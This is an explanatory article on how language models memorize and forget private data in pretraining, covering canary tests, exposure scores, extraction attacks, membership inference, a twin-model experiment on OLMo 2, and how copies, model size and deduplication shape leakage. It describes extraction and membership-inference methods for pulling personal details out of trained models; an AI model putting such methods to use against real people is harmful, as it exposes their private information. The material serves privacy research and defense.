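# How language models memorize and forget private data during pretraining

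## What memorizing private data means and how it is tested

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers train it on trillions of words, mostly scraped from the public web, and these include people's names, home addresses, phone numbers and passwords. A model has memorized a piece of this text when training on that piece has changed how the model predicts it. The model may output the text when given the words that came before it, or it may only assign the text a higher probability than it would have without that training.

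A *sensitive sequence* is a stretch of training text that contains private information, such as a name with an address, and each appearance of it in the training stream is an *occurrence*. Hundreds of thousands of training updates can follow an occurrence, and they may weaken the model's memory of the sequence or merely hide it from the usual tests. Researchers want to know what makes a model memorize a sensitive sequence, and whether the later fading protects the people whose information it contains.

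### One pass over the corpus

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. It works on a corpus cut into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The developers shuffle the documents, divide them into batches and feed the batches to the model in order, usually once each. At every position the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that went to the token that did come next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Summing the logarithms over a text gives its log-likelihood:

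log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The log-likelihood in *nats per token* is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token, divided by the number of tokens. A higher value means the model predicts the text better. Suppose each digit of a phone number is one token. A model with no information about the number gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, which is −2.3 nats per token. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9 has a log-likelihood of −0.1 nats per token.

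After each batch, the training program shifts every one of the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions) slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write the step as

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights, Bₜ for the batch at step t, and ∇L for the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The learning rate η sets the step size. Each occurrence directly affects the model through only one such step.

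*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). Each update of the 7-billion-parameter model used 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens took roughly 930,000 updates. An email address ten tokens long makes up only about one part in 400,000 of a single update, so it is slightly surprising that such a model memorizes any email addresses at all.

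The *learning-rate schedule* sets how the learning rate changes over a training run. For OLMo 2, the rate rose from zero to its peak over the first 2,000 updates, then fell along a cosine curve aimed at a tenth of the peak. In a shorter second stage, called *mid-training*, cooldown or annealing, it fell linearly to zero. Pretraining took at least 90% of the computation and drew more than 95% of its data from the web. Mid-training took the remaining 5 to 10% of the computation and used selected data: the better web pages, academic papers and synthetic mathematics. This arrangement is common. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes high-quality data as a usual ingredient of the phase when the rate drops fast, and also covers schedules that hold the rate constant for most of the run before the drop. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the successor family, AI2 pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens,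 mid-trained on 100 billion, and then added a stage to extend the length of text the model can handle.

During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called *checkpoints*. Research on memorization depends heavily on them because they let an experimenter test the same model before and after a given batch. AI2 released thousands of checkpoints for OLMo 2. The finished model need not be the last checkpoint of one run. AI2 mid-trained the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 three times, on differently ordered data, and averaged the three results.

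### How private data gets into the corpus

Phone numbers and other private data enter training corpora unintentionally, as part of the web pages. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran pattern-matching detectors over the Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens, and checked 1,750 of the detections by hand to see how many were real. After correcting for false positives, they estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and 280,000 US phone numbers. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned Common Crawl, the archive of web snapshots behind many corpora, and found about 12,000 keys and passwords that still worked. Despite the title, the scan covered the public archive, not any company's own filtered copy. Corpora of captioned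 images also contain private data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports 168 validated résumés in one of them and breaks them down by the country of the addresses they disclosed.

Filters help remove private data that has a fixed format. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, searched its main web and code sources for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It replaced each match with a placeholder on pages with five or fewer matches, and dropped pages with six or more. Such filters miss street addresses, medical histories and passwords, which have no single recognizable format.

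### Canaries and the exposure score

One direct way to test whether a model memorizes secrets is to plant one in its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a single sentence containing a social security number, 078-05-1120, to a small collection of financial news and trained a small network on it. Given the words "My social security number is 078-", the network completed the number. It did so even though it had fewer parameters than the training text had characters and the researchers had stopped training before it began to overfit, which is when predictions on new text start to get worse. Both facts went against the common assumption that memorization results from training for too long.

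An invented secret of this kind is a *canary*, after the bird in the coal mine. Whether the model completes it is a crude measure, yes or no, so the same work introduced a graded one. The experimenter draws the canary at random from a known set of candidates, such as all nine-digit numbers in a fixed sentence. After training, the experimenter computes the probability the model assigns to each candidate and finds the canary's rank in the list, with 1 for the most probable. Then

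exposure score = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A nine-digit number has 10⁹ candidates, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the canary ranks first, log₂(1) is zero and the exposure score is about 30 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 the score is about 20 bits. At rank 500 million, the middle of the list, it is 1 bit, which is typical for a number the model was not trained on. The score therefore measures, in bits, how much access to the model shortens the search for the secret.

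Ranking a canary against candidates that differ only in their random part makes the measure fair, because without memorization no candidate should rank systematically higher than another. Raw probability is a poor guide, because a good model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than a string of four unrelated words, even if only the unrelated words were in its training data. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues inserted "The random number is 281265017". It ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

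A model that gives the secret the top rank will not necessarily print it. In that experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the canary began with 2, so a user who let the model continue would have got a different number. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the formula unchanged, measures recovery separately. Scores from different candidate sets also can't be compared directly, because 10 bits is a perfect score for a secret with 1,024 possible values but a middling one for a nine-digit number.

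### Extraction

Canaries measure what happens to invented text. For text already in the corpus, the usual test is *extraction*, which means getting the model to output a training sequence. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) first demonstrated this on a large model in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, using GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 600,000 samples, selected 1,800 that seemed likely to be memorized because they were much more probable under GPT-2 than by an independent measure, and checked these against the training data with OpenAI's help. Of these, 604 were verbatim copies. Forty-six contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. One sample gave the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in only one training document.

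GPT-2's training made about twelve passes over its data, so even an item that appeared in only one document was repeated about twelve times. The model still hardly overfitted on average, with a loss on training text only about 10% lower than on new text. The attack found the exceptions, which were items the model had memorized despite this small average difference.

Later researchers usually know what is in the training corpus, so they can test more directly. They give the model the text just before a sensitive sequence in a training document and check whether it produces that sequence. With *greedy* decoding, the program picks the most probable token at every step, so each prompt has only one possible continuation, which either matches the sequence or doesn't. Subramani and colleagues ran this test on the 483 pieces of personal information they had verified by hand in the Pile, using up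 to 80 preceding tokens. Pythia 6.9B, an open model trained on that corpus, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The rate was nearly 20% for email addresses and about 3% for phone numbers without a country code.

Most deployed models do not decode greedily. They sample, and a continuation that is never the single likeliest one can still come up. *Probabilistic* extraction takes this into account by computing the probability q that one sampled continuation matches the target exactly, which requires no sampling at all: the tester feeds in the true tokens and multiplies the probabilities of each. The chance of at least one match in n independent attempts is

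1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a string as (n, p)-discoverable if it appears at least once in n completions with probability p or more. If the chance q that a single completion contains the string is 1%, greedy decoding may well miss it, but 300 sampled completions will include it at least once with a probability of about 95%. The survey also cites a finding that random sampling reveals nearly twice as much leakage as greedy decoding.

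### When reproduced text is not memorized text

Greedy extraction can miss memorized text, and it can also make text seem memorized when the model only guessed it. For example, if the prompt contains the name Anna Berg and the name of her employer, a model may produce anna.berg@ followed by the right domain even if that address was never in its training data.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested multilingual models in 32 languages by prompting them with the text that preceded email addresses and phone numbers in the training corpus. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The researchers also measured overlap, the share of each address or number that already appeared in the prompt. Overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right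 and 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. For many of the phone numbers it reproduced, the prompt contained a fax number that differed by only one or two digits. When the researchers kept only the items with little overlap, almost none were reproduced.

They conclude that earlier work has substantially overestimated the risk, but the experiment doesn't fully support that. An address built from its owner's name can be both guessable and memorized, so discarding every item with high overlap removes memorized addresses along with guessable ones. The models tested also reproduced very little to begin with. The result does show that a reproduced email address is weak evidence of memorization by itself, so the 13.6% for Pythia, which was measured without a comparison group, should be read with caution.

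A better remedy is to keep all the items and measure how often the same procedure succeeds on text that the model cannot have memorized. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this is needed with a chat model that is asked to repeat a passage. The model will reproduce training text nearly perfectly, but it will do the same with text written yesterday, so its success is not evidence of memorization. The paper's rule is to run every extraction procedure on matched controls as well, which are texts from the same source, of the same length and format, but absent from training. A sequence counts as memorized only when its score beats a threshold that the controls almost never reach.

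With N controls, a candidate's p-value is the number of controls that score at least as high, plus one, divided by N + 1. If the candidate were really one more control, it would be equally likely to hold any rank among the N + 1 scores, so claiming memorization only when the p-value is at most 1% would be wrong at most 1% of the time for such text. This guarantee depends on how well the controls match the candidate. Controls that quote older material, for example, may contain training text.

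Cooper and colleagues ran their main test on OLMo 2 32B, using Wikipedia passages. Because the training corpus is public, they could select 5,000 passages that it contained, from entries dated before the training cutoff, and 5,000 from 2024 entries, which were too late to be included. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and had it generate the next ten with greedy decoding. The model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, which a study without controls would have reported as the extraction rate. It also reproduced 1.84% of the later passages, which gives the false-positive rate. About 24% of the apparent extractions would therefore be expected even if the model had not been trained on the passages. For 50-token continuations, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% rests on one passage that turned out to be contamination.

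The longer test gives stronger evidence. With probabilistic scores and the false-positive rate held at about 0.1%, the share of passages above the baseline was 2.64% for the 50-token test and 1.06% for the ten-token test.

Sensitive sequences are mostly short, so a model might produce one by chance, but predictability matters more than length. A model can often guess ten tokens of encyclopedia prose, but one that produces ten random digits after the right name, with no near copy in the prompt, is very unlikely to have guessed them. The canary test controls for guessing by comparing the inserted sequence with matched candidates that the experimenter did not insert.

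### Membership inference and the missing counterfactual

A model can retain a trace of a training text even when it is very unlikely to output that text. *Membership inference* is a test for such traces. The tester computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to a document, then uses the score to decide whether the document was a *member*, meaning that it was in the training data.

The tester sets a threshold on the score so that the test wrongly flags 1% of non-members, then measures the share of members it flags. This share is the *true-positive rate at 1% false positives*, and random guessing would score 1%. Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC describes the whole ranking, so it can be well above chance even when the test can identify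 hardly any single document with confidence. The true-positive rate is more useful for privacy complaints because they usually concern a single document.

Membership tests are hard to evaluate for the same reason as extraction. Many benchmarks took members from before a training cutoff and non-members from after it, so the two groups differed in topic and style. Some simple classifiers that did not use the model outperformed the published attacks on these benchmarks.

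What all these tests try to approximate is a comparison that a single training run does not provide. *Counterfactual memorization* is the difference between how well a model predicts a text and how well the same model would have predicted it without training on it. Lesci and colleagues write it as

τ = Y(x; g) − Y(x; ∞)

where Y is the log-likelihood of text x at some checkpoint, g is the step at which the text was in the batch, and ∞ means never. The first term is there to be measured. The second describes a model that does not exist. One can estimate it by training many models on different subsets of the data, which is expensive and yields an average over models when the interest is usually in one. Lesci and colleagues borrow a cheaper method from economics. They track the log-likelihood of a batch from just before the model trained on it, and subtract the change over the same period on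 text that was never in training. This works for whole batches, provided that the two groups would otherwise have improved in parallel. It does not give the answer for one document.

### A model and its twin

In October 2026, a group at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm came close to constructing the missing counterfactual model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes how they repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, the one-billion-parameter version, which covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates. They could do this because AI2 had published the checkpoint where the stage begins, the data, and the random seed that fixes the data's order. They kept the same data in the same order, but swapped some of the official text for documents of their own. AI2's released model serves as the counterfactual because it went through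 the same training without those documents.

The documents were mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The researchers arranged them in 7,814 pairs, matched on source, length and how well the model predicted them before the stage began. They chose by coin flip which document in each pair went into training. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens. For each document, the study calculates the log-likelihood per token under the new model minus the log-likelihood per token under the twin. Within each pair, it then subtracts the held-out document's value from the inserted document's value.

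The second subtraction was necessary because the new model predicted arXiv papers better than its twin even when neither had trained on them. This general improvement averaged 0.0421 nats per token, probably because the new model had trained on so many other arXiv papers. Including a paper in training improved its prediction by a further 0.0232 nats per token. If the two models had been compared without matched papers, most of the measured gain would have come from the general improvement.

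The clearest results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document occurred once, in a batch of about two million tokens, and a search of all the released training data found no earlier copy. That single occurrence raised the log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token, which means the probability of each token rose by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, too often to be explained by chance.

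Yet the trace rarely identifies the document. Even with the twin as the reference, which no real investigator would have, the AUC was 0.767 and the true-positive rate was 3.8% at 1% false positives. The average effect was 0.0221, but its standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, so the inserted documents' scores were only slightly shifted and largely overlapped with the others'.

Even a detection rate of 3.8% overstates the test's usefulness when few of the documents were in the training data. If 200 of 100,000 documents (0.2%) were used in training, the test flags about eight of them and about a thousand of the others, so more than 99% of the documents it flags were not in the training data.

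Scores that use only the target model did even worse, with AUCs of about 0.52 to 0.57 and a true-positive rate of at most 1.6%. A reference model that someone could realistically train, using the same recipe with a different random order, was nearly as good as the twin, with an AUC of 0.745, though it had the advantage of AI2's exact data. The checkpoint from before mid-training, which anyone can download, reached only 0.603.

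The same weak signal can show that a collection was in the training data when it is combined across many documents. The mean effect is about 0.71 standard deviations, so a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 13 matched pairs to succeed 80% of the time (((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3, rounded up). It needs 14 pairs with the retrained reference and 87 with the public checkpoint. In principle, the test could detect an archive of someone's blog posts even if it could not detect any single post. The pairs must be well matched, though. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that were not in training with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly declared the papers members in more than 99.9% of trials.

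Single documents are easier to detect in some sources than in others. With a separate threshold for each source, the true-positive rate averaged 16.5% and reached 52% for StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic. These per-source figures rest on few non-members, and the researchers added both this analysis and the collection test after fixing their original plan. They also placed each inserted document at the start of a training window, which may have made it easier to detect than text in ordinary training. The study covers one small model and one training stage. Its scores average over whole documents, so a large change in the dozen tokens of a phone number would barely affect the score of a page with thousands of tokens. The study therefore bears only indirectly on whether a model has memorized such a number.

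### What a failed test leaves open

A canary test that finds nothing shows only that one method failed on one kind of planted text. It cannot show that a model will never reveal private text, though the makers of deployed systems have drawn that conclusion. Google trained Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in emails, on the messages of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in its training data up to 10,000 times each and found exposure scores no higher than 10, far too low for their extraction method to work. They wrote that suitable limits on rare phrases could "empirically ensure that the model is never at risk" of revealing private text.

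Results can depend heavily on the test method. When prompted with "3.14159" and decoded greedily, GPT-2 gave 25 correct digits of pi. A more thorough search of its likely continuations gave 500, and greedy decoding with the prompt "pi is 3.14159" gave 799, all with the same weights. The effect was smaller in the OLMo 2 experiment, where dividing each document's score by an estimate of its own noise raised the true-positive rate from 3.8% to 8.8% on the same models and documents. A better statistic may still be found.

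A model can also memorize text that it is very unlikely to output. Cooper and colleagues measured how probable every passage of *The Da Vinci Code* was under Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on the book, and used a later novel by the same author as the control. Passages covering 68.5% of the book were more probable than anything comparable in the control, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. An extraction test with that many attempts would have missed most of what the model had memorized. The comparison with the control also gives only a minimum, because a passage that falls below its threshold may still be memorized in a way that this prompt and score do not detect.

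*Measured leakage* is what a set of tests recovers from a model. It is a lower bound on what the model can leak, because a better attack can recover more from the same model. No number of failed attacks establishes an upper bound, which has to come from the way the model was trained. The standard one is differential privacy, a proven limit on how much any one record can change the distribution of trained models. It holds against every test, including those not yet invented.

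## Copies, model size and corpus size

How well a model memorizes a sensitive sequence depends strongly on how often the sequence occurs in training, the model's size, and the amount of other training text. These influences are hard to separate in finished models because a sentence that appears on many websites is often also easy to predict, and developers usually train larger models on more data. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers insert texts themselves and choose the number of copies at random.

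### How memorization grows with copies

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured the share of training sequences that a model reproduces when prompted with the text before them. This share grew log-linearly with the number of copies of a sequence in the training data, so multiplying the copies by a fixed factor added roughly a fixed amount to the share. It grew in the same way with model size and prompt length, although the pattern was more complicated across different families of models.

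Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generate a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If the relationship is a power law, the rate grows with the cube of the number of copies.

The OLMo 2 experiment with a model and its twin helps to reconcile the two results, which seem to conflict because cubic growth is faster than log-linear growth. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times, always in different batches, and measured how much more the log-likelihood of these papers rose than that of matched papers they left out. The table's third column is calculated from the second: a gain of g nats per token multiplies the probability of a 50-token passage by e^(50g).

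| Copies | Gain (nats per token) | Factor for a 50-token passage | Papers detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 3 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 7 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 55 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2,900 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 13 million | – |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | – |

The gain per token is nearly proportional to the number of copies (the fitted exponent is 1.00) and does not level off by 32 copies. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a linear gain per token becomes an exponential gain for the passage. Eight copies raise its probability about 900 times as much as one copy does. This is close to Kandpal and colleagues' result, but the match is partly luck because the models, texts and passage length all differ.

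Repetition can raise a passage's probability by an enormous factor and still leave it too unlikely to extract. If a model predicts ordinary text at −2.5 nats per token, a 50-token passage has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴. Training on 32 copies raises that to about 10⁻³⁸, which is still too low for anyone to see the model produce the passage in practice. The passages that can be extracted were already easy to predict or gained far more than average from repetition. How many there are depends on how widely passages vary, so the share of extractable text can rise slowly while the probability of each text rises fast.

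Detection also improves more slowly than the average gain, because the gain varies more between papers as the number of copies increases. From one copy to eight, the average gain grows almost sevenfold, but measured in standard deviations across pairs, it grows only from 0.61 to 2.21. The detection rates are rough because each level above one copy has only about 100 pairs, so one or two left-out papers determine the threshold. If only 0.2% of the suspected papers had been in training, 87% of those flagged at the eight-copy detection rate would be false alarms.

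The clearest curve relating extraction to repetition comes from a smaller experiment by von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that they repeated between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the model 100 tokens from an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model assigned them a joint probability of at least 0.1%. This test is strict because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 81% on average. Only 3,279 of roughly 337,000 passages passed. Extraction was rare at low repetition and rose with more copies, but additional copies eventually had less effect.

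A second model trained on the same sources used a fill-in-the-middle format, which is common for models that write code. The training program cuts a document into three pieces and moves the middle piece to the end, so that the model learns to fill gaps. Because the cuts fell in different places each time, each copy of an excerpt looked slightly different. Extraction from this model started lower than from the ordinary model, rose roughly linearly with the number of copies, and overtook it at 128 copies. Varying the copies therefore delayed verbatim memorization but did not prevent it.

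### The Hubble experiment

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied copies, model size and corpus size together in *Hubble*. They trained eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 billion and 500 billion tokens of filtered web text) and two conditions (with and without inserted texts). The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one, in the same shuffled order.

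The inserted texts included book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies, court cases, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each text to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher levels. They first searched the corpus for matches to the longer texts and removed 7,540 documents, so that existing copies would not add to the planned number. They placed each copy between two ordinary documents without splitting it. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

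The texts with zero copies are matched controls for the others, and the models without insertions provide a second check. To test whether one kind of inserted text affects memorization of another, the researchers trained three more 1B models, each with only one category of insertions. Each behaved like the main model on its own category.

Most of the privacy evidence comes from biographies of invented people. The researchers filled a template with details drawn from YAGO, a database of real-world facts. Each biography gives a name, nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long random identifier. The researchers drew names, birthplaces and universities to fit the nationality, which makes the biographies plausible but some details guessable. The European Court of Human Rights cases added natural text about real applicants.

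### Which personal details a tester can recover

The researchers then tried to recover one missing detail at a time. In some tests the model chose among ten candidates (15 for email addresses), and in others it had to write the detail out, which was harder. They also varied how much the tester already knew.

Attacks on the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens succeeded almost 100% of the time with only 16 copies of a biography in the training data, provided the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the person's name. The high success rate therefore applies to someone who already has most of a record, in its original wording, and wants the last field. A stranger who looks up a name is closer to the name-only case.

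Short prompts work badly partly because they do not resemble the training text. A prompt that goes straight from the name to the university omits the sentences that came between them in training. When the tester supplied only the name and nationality, success generally declined for details that came later in the biography.

Three kinds of detail broke this pattern:

- **Email addresses** were recoverable with every type of prompt. The wrong candidates closely resembled the right address, yet the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens still chose correctly 86% of the time for highly duplicated biographies.
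- **Occupations** were hard to recover. Given the name and nationality, the models chose the right one less than half the time, while other details reached near-perfect accuracy at high copy counts.
- **Random identifiers** came last in the biography, but the models could pick them out of a list and could write them out when given the full preceding text. Given just the name, they produced a generic sentence instead.

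Nobody can guess the identifier, so these results show memorization that a test using only the name would have missed. By contrast, even the models without insertions could often guess nationality from the name.

The chat logs were a test of whether a model reveals information that the text only implies. Each log had an invented username and came from a person playing a character, and the character's description was never in training. The models did little better than chance when asked which of ten descriptions matched a username. In the reverse task, picking which of ten usernames matched a description, the 8B model trained on the smaller corpus reached 34% on chats with 64 copies, against 10% for guessing.

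In another experiment, the researchers replaced the identical copies with paraphrases. They had another language model reword the biography for each planned copy, and kept a version only if an automatic check found every detail in it. On the easiest test, where the tester has everything except one detail, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 100% to 89%. But when the tester had only the name, accuracy was higher than after training on identical copies, at least at high copy counts. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model remembers the facts when the wording varies, and the exact string when it is repeated. However, models trained on reworded multiple-choice questions did no better than chance on the originals.

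The biography result matters most for privacy because a real person's details usually appear in different texts, such as a staff page, a conference programme, a planning application and a local news story, rather than in many copies of the same paragraph. This variety seems to make the details easier to retrieve from a name.

### Larger models need fewer copies

In Hubble, the 8B model memorized more than the 1B model on every task at the same number of copies. This agrees with the results of Carlini and colleagues and with the earlier *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the AUC of the simplest membership test, which uses only the log-likelihood, for both model sizes trained on 500 billion tokens. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

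| Copies | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.552 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

For book passages, 16 copies in the 8B model leave about the same trace as 64 copies in the 1B model. The two are also fairly close for biographies. So about seven times as many parameters had roughly the same effect as four times as many copies. This rule of thumb comes from two models and one corpus, and it may not hold at larger scales.

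The shape of the model matters too, though less. Wei and colleagues trained 1B models with 8, 16 and 32 layers and adjusted their width to keep the number of parameters constant. The 32-layer model memorized slightly more than the standard 16-layer model, and the 8-layer model memorized less.

One explanation for the effect of size is storage capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate capacity in bits and report how the estimates vary with training sequence length and the number of distinct tokens. Their predictions of total memorization across different sequence lengths were off by 1.7% on average. Controlled studies of this kind use small models and synthetic data. Random strings are useful for measuring capacity because they contain no pattern to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them.

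A model's capacity limits how much it can memorize in total, but this offers little protection to any one person. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can store four bits per parameter. Hubble's larger model, which has 8.3 billion parameters, could then hold about 33 billion bits. That is a third of a bit for each token of the smaller corpus and 0.07 bits for each token of the larger, too little to store either corpus word for word. But a random ten-digit phone number takes only 33 bits, a billionth of the total. The model has room for it, and whether the model memorizes it depends on training.

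Developers can test a small model to predict what a large model trained on the same data will memorize before they pay to train it, but the small model tends to give too low an estimate. At 16 copies, the 1B model scores 0.552 on book passages, which looks like almost no memorization, while the 8B model scores 0.732. Some effects appear only in the larger model. The researchers could not get the 1B model to write out personal details after it had trained on paraphrased biographies, so a developer who tested only that model would have missed the name-only result. The 8B model also memorized passages from popular books slightly better than passages from obscure ones, while the 1B model showed no noticeable difference.

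*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) offers a reason why extrapolation from small models to larger ones fails. It compares the gradients of different documents, which are the directions in which training on each document pushes the weights. In small models, two documents have similar gradients when they share words. In more capable models, documents with the same meaning also have similar gradients, even when one is a translation of the other. A larger model therefore trains, in effect, on more copies of the same information than a smaller one does on the same corpus. Averages from small models can still show which kinds of text are at risk, but they are of little use for predicting which individual phone numbers a larger model will memorize.

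### Larger corpora and dilution

Wei and colleagues found that on nearly all their tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the model trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. They call this *dilution* and recommend it as a way to reduce risk. Sixteen copies amount to 0.16 per billion tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.032 in the larger, which would need 80 copies to match the smaller corpus's frequency.

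They conclude that the frequency of sensitive data relative to the size of the corpus determines the risk. The experiment shows only that a fixed number of copies leaves a weaker trace after a longer run. A longer run also spreads the copies further apart. The 100-billion-token models went through 48,000 updates and the 500-billion-token models through 238,500, so 16 copies were on average about 3,000 updates apart in the shorter run and 15,000 in the longer one. In the longer run, each trace had more time to fade before the next copy renewed it, and more training usually followed the last copy. The learning-rate schedule was also stretched over the longer run. The main experiment changes all of these at once, so it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from frequency and how much from spacing.

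Results from a much larger training run suggest that relative frequency is not sufficient on its own. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested OLMo 3 32B, whose corpus of about six trillion tokens they had indexed in full. They took 1,000 random training documents, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations. They then checked how many continuations matched the next 50 tokens exactly, and grouped the documents by how often the full 100-token opening occurred in the corpus:

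| Occurrences in the corpus | Documents tested | Continuations that matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 0.2% |
| 2–9 | 703 | 0.9% |
| 10 or more | 211 | 2.8% |

Nine copies in six trillion tokens is 0.0015 per billion, which is lower than the frequency of a single copy in Hubble's larger corpus. If reproduction depended only on frequency, the model should have reproduced almost none of the documents in the middle row. The model has four times as many parameters as Hubble's larger model, which may explain part of the difference. This test had no matched controls, so the rest could be due to predictable text or to near-copies that weren't counted.

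The same test gave very different rates for Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text. Comma reproduced 48.5% of continuations for documents with ten or more copies, though only 26 documents were in that group. The number of copies predicts which texts in a corpus are most at risk, but the rates measured for one model do not apply to another.

Dilution works when the added text doesn't contain the sensitive sequence, as in Hubble, where the number of copies stayed fixed while the corpus grew. A developer who scrapes more of the web, however, will also collect more pages that mention the same people. If someone's address appears as often in the new pages as in the old ones, the number of copies grows with the corpus and the address's relative frequency does not fall. The larger scrape also brings in other people's private data.

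### What deduplication removes and misses

*Deduplication* aims to reduce memorization by deleting documents that match another document in the corpus, or long passages that also appear elsewhere. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that it does not make a model worse at predicting new text and sometimes makes it better, even though the model trains on less data. *Merlin* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that removing exact repeated passages reduces verbatim memorization about tenfold. Kandpal and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data were considerably more secure against extraction and tests for memorized sequences.

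Deduplication is worth doing because it targets the text that models memorize best and does little harm to model quality. However, it misses repeated text that falls outside its definition of a copy.

A program that removes only identical documents misses near-copies. If ten websites carry the same staff directory, each with a different date and footer, the program keeps all ten. According to *Merlin*, earlier work on "mosaic memory" found that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies. By that estimate, the ten pages count as about 8.2 exact copies (1 + 9 × 0.8).

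Near-copies are common even in carefully cleaned corpora. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that near-duplicate documents, paraphrased templates and pages with redundant content survive aggressive filtering. It also notes that developers have begun to train on the same data more than once because they are running out of high-quality public text. Even if a corpus is perfectly deduplicated, four passes over it expose the model to every sequence four times.

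The OLMo 3 results give some idea of how much repetition remains. Of the 1,000 documents that Barmina and colleagues sampled, only 86 had an opening that occurred just once in the corpus. They note that the copies were often in adjacent, nearly identical documents.

The most important limitation of deduplication for privacy is that it compares documents, while a person's details can appear in documents that have nothing else in common. A phone number that appears in a classified advert, a club newsletter and a court notice is only a few tokens long, and a program that deleted every repeated string of that length would also delete common phrases, dates and street names. The paraphrase experiment in Hubble imitates this situation. No two biographies were the same, but the 8B model still revealed the details. If larger models also treat translations as near-duplicates, then publishing a notice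 in several languages adds to the number of copies too.

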